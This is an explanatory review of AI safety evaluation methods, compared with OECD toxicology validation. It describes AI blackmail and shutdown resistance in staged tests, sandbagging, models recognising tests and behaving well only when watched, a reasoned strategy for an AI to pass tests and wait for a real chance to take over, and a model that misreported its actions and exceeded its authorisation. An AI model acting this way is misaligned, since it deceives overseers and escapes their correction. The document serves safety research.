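Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI criticise this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want an AI to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Herb Terrace, who led one of those projects, reviewed videos of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

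Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers may prompt AI models in much the same way. The blackmail scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so the blackmail rate is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a less contrived situation. Many such studies also lack a control condition that could rule out a more ordinary explanation. In some shutdown tests, for example, researchers tell a model both to complete its task at all costs and to shut down, then report that it resists shutdown if it sometimes keeps working. A model might be just as inconsistent if it were told to recommend one dessert but also informed that another is better, and nobody would consider that dangerous.

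In their analogy with acting, a good actor can improvise a convincing gangster, but the performance doesn't show how the actor will behave offstage. Language models can play many roles, and a scene with an affair, a deadline and a threat reads like the start of a thriller. If the model is only continuing the story, the 96% mostly measures how strongly the scene suggests blackmail.

### The case for taking the alarm seriously

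Defenders of these tests claim only that safety training did not rule out blackmail. Repeated blackmail by a safety-trained model is enough to prove that, even if its frequency in ordinary use is unknown. Summerfield and colleagues rightly warn that a single strange answer could be a random mistake, but random mistakes can't explain a blackmail rate of 96%.

Simple obedience also doesn't explain why models kept blackmailing people after the researchers told them not to use personal affairs as leverage. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that this was a failure of training. He added that the tests left out other safeguards that could still have prevented the harm, such as monitoring the agent's output.

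The acting analogy is also weaker when the model is an agent. An actor who plays a blackmailer sends no real threats, but an agent with access to a company's email account can send them whether or not it is playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the reason for the behaviour still matters, because people can tell a fully obedient model what to do. On this view, a model that schemes only on instruction would be much less worrying than one that forms harmful aims of its own.

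Later research by Anthropic supports parts of both arguments. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model misbehaved mainly because Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without the tools an agent uses. They think that, without suitable training, the model treated the scene as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it would expect an AI in such a story to behave. In one sabotage scene, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

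This explanation resembles the acting analogy, but it doesn't make the alarm false. Real work could also resemble a dramatic story, and a model with the same gap in its training might respond the same way. Similar behaviour has since affected a real person, the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured during AISI's cyber tests. The blackmail result was therefore a good reason to improve the training, even though it couldn't be used to predict how many customers' agents would blackmail anyone.

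### Training the behaviour away

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting the temptation to misbehave in scenes like those in the test. Misbehaviour across three honeypots, including the blackmail scene, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

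They matched that result with a much smaller set of examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These conversations looked quite different from the test, since the AI had no tools and no dilemma of its own. The resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment. Training on scenes like the test did not produce the same improvement, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

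Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial honeypots, and its rate of blackmail in testing was near zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The low blackmail rate was therefore poor evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The result is better evidence for the later models, because only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenes of this type. But the scene has been public since June 2025, and newer models' training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the study.

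### A test that its subject can recognise

A chemical's toxicity doesn't depend on whether it is being tested, but a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, even if it is able to do the harm. This differs from the case of TGN1412, where the monkeys stayed healthy because they couldn't react to the drug as people did. If a model behaves this way, the ordering assumption is false for it, however tempting the scenario is.

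*The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations*, an essay on the limits of such tests, proposes imagining a clever person with private aims in the model's place. An exam can still show whether that person speaks French, because a translator normally has no reason to hide it. But a dishonest employee can behave well while observed, so organisations such as banks rely on cameras, audits and second signatures rather than on an honesty test.

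A system can recognise a test without being conscious or intending to deceive. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. The essay also acknowledges that AI testers have advantages over employers. They can examine a model's internal workings and run it thousands of times without it remembering the earlier runs.

Adding temptation to a scenario could make a test less sensitive, because the model may find the scenario harder to believe. In toxicology, by contrast, raising the dose often makes a weak effect easier to see. Suppose a model commits blackmail in 55% of runs when it thinks the scenario is real and in 6.5% when it thinks it is being tested. If it believes the scenario in 90% of runs, testers will see blackmail in about 50% of runs. They then strengthen the motive and make blackmail easier, which raises the rate to 80% when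 the model believes the scenario. But if it now believes the scenario in only 30% of runs, the overall rate falls to about 29%.

If every hazardous model recognised the test and behaved well, passing it would provide no evidence that a model is safe.

The figures of 55.1% and 6.5% don't prove that believing the scene was real caused the blackmail. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model concluded, and the runs may have differed in other ways. For example, a model already heading towards blackmail might be more likely to describe the situation as real. To test for causation, researchers would have to change the model's belief and see whether its behaviour changed too.

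### Measuring evaluation awareness

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test. The models often answered correctly. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is different from recognising one's own situation. A program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without detecting whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

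In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activations of six open models. They used a probe, a simple calculation that scores each prompt based on those activations. They built it by comparing the activations for pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then checked whether it could distinguish real conversations from questions in an honesty test. Given a random real conversation and a random test question, the probe at each model's best layer ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time.

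The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another AI model read 3,000 answers from each one and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's scores poorly predicted which answers contained such signs. Testers therefore can't assume that a model believed a scenario was real just because it never called it a test.

However, the probe may have detected differences in style and subject between honesty-test questions and ordinary chat, rather than awareness of being tested. A model could register those differences without using them to decide how to behave. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing the activations towards the "evaluation" side could make models mention tests more often, but pushing them the other way did not consistently reduce such remarks, which were already rare. These experiments measured what the models wrote about being tested, so they don't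 show whether a less aware model would misbehave more.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers reran the blackmail scene with a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that they had trained to believe facts in its prompt. The model could read and send emails over as many as 22 turns. With no statement added to the prompt, it committed blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. When the researchers added a statement that the scene was a real deployment, it did so in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where in the prompt they put the statement.

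None of these counts shows a clear change. The model had called the scene a test in only five of 120 runs, so the experiment had little awareness to remove. The groups were also fairly small. Even for the placement with 20 cases, the results are compatible with a slight fall in the blackmail rate or with a rise from about 11% to about 25%. The experiment can't show what would happen with a model that usually recognises tests.

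Some leading models have shown enough awareness of being tested to undermine the tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what people want. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

### Opportunities that cost too much to stage

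More realistic scenes might solve this problem, but they cost more to build. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, a 2026 essay by Vojta and Tomáš, argues that a sufficiently capable AI can recognize a test without finding a flaw in the scene. It can estimate how much the scene would cost to fake and compare that with what a tester would likely spend.

An AI that is capable, has harmful aims, plans ahead and broadly knows how people test it could behave well by default and act on its aims only when it was confident that an opportunity was real. If someone typed that they controlled a country's nuclear weapons and asked for advice, the AI would assume it was a test, because the message takes only a minute to write. A standard benchmark also takes few resources to run, perhaps a few hundred dollars.

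Faking a spying operation with unrestricted internet access would be much harder. The AI could choose its own targets, so the testers would have to prepare everything it might look at, including private documents, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. All of it would also have to be consistent, because the AI would need to find only a few contradictions to realize the operation was fake. Ten invented facts form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and 100 form 4,950.

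Vojta and his co-author expect powerful AI to meet such situations eventually, because companies and governments will want to use it for important work. For example, a developer that uses AI to build its next model has to give it a lot of real data. If the AI can foresee this, it can behave well in every test before deployment and wait. Vojta and his co-author conclude that passing those tests would then give no evidence of what the AI would do with a real opportunity to seize power.

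They don't claim that such an AI is likely. They also call their central claim a conjecture, since they have no formal proof and no good measure of how the effort needed to build a convincing test grows with the complexity of the task. They still think tests are useful for catching AI systems that don't plan in this way. The blackmail study caught several of these, which misbehaved even though its scene took little effort to write.

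The essay considers several remedies. Testers could withhold information from the AI, but they would have to withhold it in deployment too, and an AI can't do someone's taxes without knowing their income. Developers could also ask the AI not to investigate whether it is in a test, and they could treat disobedience as a warning. The essay supports trying this, but notes that some tasks would reveal the answer even to an AI that wasn't looking for it.

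One reader replied that the AI can't be sure what year it is. A scene that would be too expensive to fake in 2026 might be cheap to fake in 2032, and testers then could give the AI only data from before 2026. Vojta agreed that such tests would be worth running, but answered that they might come too late. If an AI acts on an apparent chance to take over in 2028, and the chance is real, it will have taken over before anyone can run the tests in 2032.

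The reader also suggested that testers could invent the scene as they went along and rewind the AI whenever it noticed a contradiction. Vojta agreed that this was possible in principle, but doubted that it would save much effort for a complicated scene. The AI might notice an inconsistency with something from much earlier, or become suspicious for reasons the testers couldn't identify. Building much of the environment properly might eventually be easier. The dispute depends on whether faking a scene gets easier faster than AI systems get better at noticing fakes, and neither side has figures.

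### Tests built from real work

Vojta and his co-author think the most promising approach is to test AI on real tasks with real data. To test whether a model would sabotage AI research, an outsider would have to make up a fictional laboratory, but a developer already has a real one and uses models in it. OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks.

Scenarios built to tempt a model give up realism in exchange for strictness. Suppose one coding task in 10,000 gives a model a strong reason and an easy opportunity to act badly, and the model does so one time in five. A set of 54,000 ordinary tasks would contain about five such opportunities, and there would be a 34% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. A staged scenario can offer the temptation in every run. If the model believed the scenario, 14 runs would bring the chance of missing the misbehaviour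 below 5%.

Even a test built from real work has to differ from the original, because the model's actions must not have real consequences. Vojta gives the example of asking a model for help with a grant proposal that he has already submitted. The model might notice that the deadline has passed or find the confirmation email. Hiding such clues is easy for a grant proposal but could take a great deal of work for a large project.

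A model could also evade perfectly realistic tests by misbehaving rarely and at random. If testers run one test for every real use, the model's first misbehaviour is as likely to happen in real use as in a test. With nine tests for every real use, the chance that it happens in a test is 90%. With one test for every 100 real uses, the chance is about 1%. Developers can also monitor real use, but some of the harm may be irreversible by the time they detect the misbehaviour.

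### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model had behaved in internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

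Little is public about the tests. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used scenarios built to tempt the model or tasks from real work, how often the model misbehaved, or how much worse it did than the previous version.

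Comparing the new model with an earlier one gives stronger evidence of a problem than a single rate would. A contrived scenario should tempt both models, so the contrivance alone wouldn't explain why the new one did worse. The difference could still come from something other than a greater tendency to do harm. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may be more useful, but it may also use tools without permission to get past the obstacle.

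OpenAI decided to wait without needing to show that the model would harm customers. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* quotes Jain as saying that the company sets an extremely high standard of safety and alignment for models it releases to users.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI's tests could therefore be less sensitive for the new model than for the old one, and the new model might behave worse in deployment despite similar scores.

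## How toxicology and AI evaluation check a proxy test before relying on it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, publishes guidelines that governments and companies follow when they test chemicals for safety. Before it adopts a new test, the OECD wants evidence that the test works. Toxicologists call gathering this evidence validation. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) contains the main instructions for validation, which in outline have five steps.

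1. The developers state what the test is for and how the effect it measures relates to the harm that regulators want to prevent.
2. They choose reference chemicals whose effects are already known, ranging from strong to none. Someone else normally codes the samples, so that the technicians don't know which chemical they are testing.
3. Several laboratories follow the same protocol. Three or four are often enough to show whether different teams get the same results.
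4. The organisers compare the results with the known effects, using a decision rule written beforehand, and calculate the test's sensitivity and specificity.
5. The developers state the applicability domain, which is the range of substances for which the test is reliable. Some tests reliably identify harmful substances but not harmless ones.

Outside experts then review the data. Regulators don't hold every test to this standard, and the OECD acknowledges that they accept many older tests because of their long history of use. The OECD is also revising the instructions after 20 years of experience with them, partly to make clearer when a test is ready for validation, according to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, a notice from the European toxicology society ESTIV.

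### Testing for skin allergies

Some chemicals, called sensitisers, prime the immune system so that later contact causes a skin allergy. In the standard mouse test, technicians put the chemical on both ears and measure how much the immune cells in the nearby lymph nodes multiply. The test is positive if the cells multiply at least three times as much as in mice that received only the solvent. When the OECD compiled its reference data, it generally accepted a negative result only if researchers had tested a concentration of at least 50%. That is far more than most skin products contain, so the mouse test is stricter than ordinary use.

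OECD Guideline 497, first adopted in 2021, offers replacements that need no new animals. The simplest, called "2 out of 3", uses the majority result of three laboratory tests. They measure whether the chemical binds to protein fragments, whether it activates skin cells, and whether it activates a type of immune cell.

A result close to a cut-off might come out differently if technicians repeated the test. In the protein test, for example, the cut-off is an average loss of 6.38% of the fragments, and the OECD treats anything from 4.95% to 8.32% as borderline. The outcome is inconclusive unless at least two tests agree and their results are not borderline. Of 168 reference chemicals, 34 had inconclusive outcomes.

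The table gives the error rates from the OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026), leaving out inconclusive results. The last approach combines two of the laboratory tests with a software prediction based on similar chemicals.

| Test | Compared with | Chemicals | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test | People | 56 | 94% | 22% |
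| 2 out of 3 | People | 55 | 89% | 88% |
| 2 out of 3 | Mice | 134 | 82% | 85% |
| Two tests and software | People | 64 | 94% | 44% |
| Two tests and software | Mice | 156 | 93% | 67% |

The percentages imply that the mouse test caught 44 of 47 human sensitisers but cleared only two of nine harmless chemicals. The 2-out-of-3 approach caught 42 of 47 and cleared seven of eight. A negative result from the mouse test therefore divides the odds that a chemical is a sensitiser by about 3.5, while one from the 2-out-of-3 approach divides them by about eight. The mouse test is more sensitive, but its negative result is weaker evidence because the test also flags most harmless chemicals.

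The advantage of 2 out of 3 shrinks if it has to give an answer for every chemical. Its sensitivity then falls to 83% and its specificity to 82%, so a negative result divides the odds that a chemical is harmful by about five. The specificities of both tests are also very uncertain, because they come from so few harmless chemicals. The mouse test's true specificity could be as high as 60% and that of 2 out of 3 as low as 47%, in which case the mouse test would have the higher specificity.

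### When the reference data are wrong

The human data come mostly from patch tests on volunteers. An OECD group collected 2,277 results going back to the 1950s, but about 73% of the usable ones didn't show whether the chemical was a sensitiser, mainly because researchers had usually tested only one dose. The group could classify 66 of the reference chemicals, and only 11 of those were harmless. In its 2005 instructions, the OECD had already noted that researchers rarely have human data on harmless chemicals, which makes it hard to measure how often a test gives a false alarm. Without human data, researchers use animal data by default.

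This can make a good new test look bad. Suppose a new test correctly classified all 56 chemicals in the first row of the table. The mouse test flagged 51 of them, including seven that are harmless to people, and cleared five, including three that are harmful. Judged against the mouse results, the perfect test would seem to catch only 44 of 51 sensitisers (86%) and clear only two of five harmless chemicals (40%).

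The same problem complicated a dispute about fat-soluble chemicals. Among chemicals that the mouse test classed as sensitisers, the laboratory tests missed more of the fat-soluble ones than of the others. One suggested reason was that they dissolve poorly in the watery test fluids, so the cells are barely exposed to them. But most of the chemicals that the cell tests missed had still poisoned the cells, which suggests that enough had reached them. The OECD found evidence for another explanation, that the mouse test gives more false alarms for fat-soluble chemicals. Only 12 of these chemicals had usable human classifications, too few to settle the matter.

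The OECD responded cautiously by treating a negative prediction for a very fat-soluble chemical as inconclusive in the approaches that include software. Its guideline, *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2023), has sections on such limitations and on how well the approaches agree with mouse and human data, so anyone who orders the tests can look up both.

### The same steps in AI evaluation

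AI developers usually complete the first half of the first step by stating a purpose. Anthropic does this with its CB-1 threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Showing how a test score relates to that danger is harder, and the laboratory trial with novices was a rare attempt to measure that relationship.

Nobody has a set of AI models known to be dangerous or safe that could serve as reference chemicals do in toxicology. Older models that millions of people have used without a catastrophe come closest to being safe references. But they are much less capable than current models, so almost any test of general ability would distinguish them from a dangerous model. To measure specificity properly, evaluators would need harmless models as capable as the dangerous ones.

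Independent laboratories seldom repeat a developer's test. METR reviewed OpenAI's malicious training of gpt-oss but didn't repeat it. AISI runs its own cyber ranges. Their results can support or contradict a developer's conclusion, but they don't show whether another team following the developer's protocol would get the same result. Repeating a test on a closed model requires the developer's cooperation, especially if the test uses a helpful-only version.

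Published decision thresholds are also uncommon. The protein test's 6.38% cut-off is public, but OpenAI keeps its thresholds for biology and chemistry private.

Developers and institutes usually state limitations as general cautions rather than as rules for when to disregard a result. A rule like the one on fat-soluble chemicals would treat a clear result as inconclusive if, in more than a given share of runs, the model mentions being tested. One outside evaluator has already declined to assess an Anthropic model for similar reasons.

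### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can make their own reference models by planting a flaw in a model, and then check whether evaluators find it. The planted flaw is a positive control, like moxifloxacin in the heart-rhythm studies.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 flaws, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. To plant each flaw, they trained the model on either conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

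An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses identified the flaw. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool, which used another model to write many passages for the target to continue.

How the researchers planted the flaw mattered even more. With the best tool, the agent found more than 80% of the flaws planted with documents but, judging from the overall figure, only about 31% of those planted with conversations. Nobody knows which kind, if either, resembles flaws that arise by accident, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often the agent would find those.

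The benchmark also can't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a flaw and the agent's task is to find one. Someone with the list of 14 flaws could name the same ten every time and succeed in 71% of runs without examining any model. The agent didn't have the list, but the example shows why a detection rate should be reported with a false alarm rate. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 of the models, and their results appear to include those 12, so they may overstate how well the tools would work on new models.

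*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which would make the result wrongly clear the model. The researchers, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team trained five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team prove that the ability was still there. The team also gave the models odd habits as distractions, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

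The other team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers, without training the models. It classified one of the five correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still got only two of the five right. Labelling all five models harmless would have got three right, but would have missed both sandbaggers.

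The exercise did show that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, and Taylor and colleagues recommend such training before a capability test. Training on tasks other than those in the test didn't work.

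They caution that ten models, five of them from a practice game, and one team of evaluators are too few to estimate detection rates. Abilities locked behind a password may also be easier to elicit than those of a model that sandbags of its own accord. AI evaluators can't yet compare planted flaws with real ones the way sterilisation engineers can compare the toughness of their spores with that of the germs on a product.

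### Criteria that conflict

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. European Commission staff held workshops on how much testing regulators can reasonably demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), writing in a personal capacity, draw four criteria from those workshops in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*.

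- A realistic evaluation reflects the conditions of actual use.
- A sensitive one can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance.
- A specific one measures abilities that matter for the risk in question.
- A rigorous one follows the standards of measurement science, including validity and reliability.

An evaluation could meet the "sensitive" and "specific" criteria without anyone having measured how many dangerous models it misses, because the two terms don't refer to error rates here.

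Making a stricter test more realistic conflicts with its purpose. Mougan and colleagues discuss HonestCyberEval, in which a model must find and exploit software flaws but is given the code sections that contain them. An attacker would not have this help, so Mougan and colleagues regard a model's failure as informative and its success as only a weak sign of risk. Removing the help would make the test more realistic and success more worrying, but it would also make failure less reassuring.

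If a test is easy enough that a model's failure is reassuring, every new model soon passes it, and the test stops being sensitive in their sense. A very hard test has the opposite problem, since every model scores near zero.

Realism can also reduce rigour by raising the cost of each run. Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 simple runs or 30 realistic ones. If the model never succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its success rate of 0.1% in the simple test but 10% in the realistic one. CyberGym is realistic and has many cases, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three benchmarks compared.

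Evaluators can test in stages, beginning with cheap, simplified tasks and stopping if the model clearly fails. If it succeeds or the result is unclear, they move on to longer and more realistic tasks. This saves money, but a dangerous model is missed if any stage wrongly clears it. If each of two stages catches 90% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, together they catch only 81%. The first stage therefore needs the highest sensitivity, even though it is the cheapest.

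Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has determined how informative an evaluation must be before a regulator can require it. They expect the final balance between information and cost to depend partly on a value judgement.

### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. The most important of these is the ordering assumption. A developer that relied on ProtocolQA might have to state that no model scoring below 42% could guide a novice through making a virus, and explain why. Virologists could then look for counterexamples. Developers could withhold details that would alert attackers to new methods.

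The OECD asks for less on this point. It prefers evidence that a test measures part of the mechanism of harm, but it also accepts evidence that the test's results only correlate with the harm. In either case, toxicologists must also measure how often the test is wrong. Regulators can accept the 2-out-of-3 approach even though it missed five of 47 human sensitisers, because they know roughly how often it misses them. AI evaluators mostly lack such figures, so it is reasonable to expect a better argument from them.

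Barnett and Thiergart go further and propose that regulators halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They believe nobody can currently justify some of these assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear long enough before a dangerous ability for testers to notice. Applied strictly, their rule could stop work on any high-risk model. People who consider that too restrictive could still support requiring developers to declare their assumptions, which is much less burdensome. A regulator could also follow the OECD's example and treat a clear result as inconclusive when its assumptions lack support.

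### Which gaps effort could close

More effort could close several of the gaps between the two fields. Developers could publish thresholds before testing, as METR has suggested. Researchers could add harmless models to benchmarks of models with planted flaws, and judge each tool on models that weren't used to develop it. Both groups that planted flaws have released their models, so other laboratories can repeat the work.

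Evaluators could also check their tests on models from real incidents, though this would provide only a few cases. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI could check which of its earlier tests would have flagged the model involved.

Checking a proxy test requires funding. Even in toxicology, where validation is well established, the OECD's *Workshop report on operational and financial aspects of validation* records that meeting participants saw a need for more public funding, including for independent review.

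AI models change too quickly for validation this slow, and money can't change that. The expert group for Guideline 497 worked from 2018 to 2021, even though laboratories had already validated the component tests. That work was worthwhile because chemicals don't change, so a patch test from the 1970s can still provide reference data. If an AI evaluation took three years to validate, several generations of models would have replaced the ones used to check it. Evaluators can validate a general method, such as training on a correct answer, but they would have to check it again on each new generation.

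The shortage of real harms is also hard to overcome, because nobody wants more harm to occur. AI evaluators have very few models known to have caused serious harm, so they are unsure of their tests' sensitivity. This matters more than specificity when a developer wants to rely on a passing result. Toxicologists studying skin allergies have the opposite problem. They have plenty of known sensitisers but few chemicals known to be harmless, so they are unsure of their tests' specificity.

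Toxicologists only have to hide a chemical's identity from the technicians, but AI evaluators also have to hide the test from the model because, unlike a chemical, a model can react to being tested. Planting a flaw in a model, such as training it to underperform without a password, is a poor way to check whether the test is well hidden, because that model may not adapt to new methods of detection as a capable model with its own aims might. The OECD wants detailed protocols to be public so that other laboratories can repeat a test, but a published AI test may enter the training data of later models and help them recognise it.
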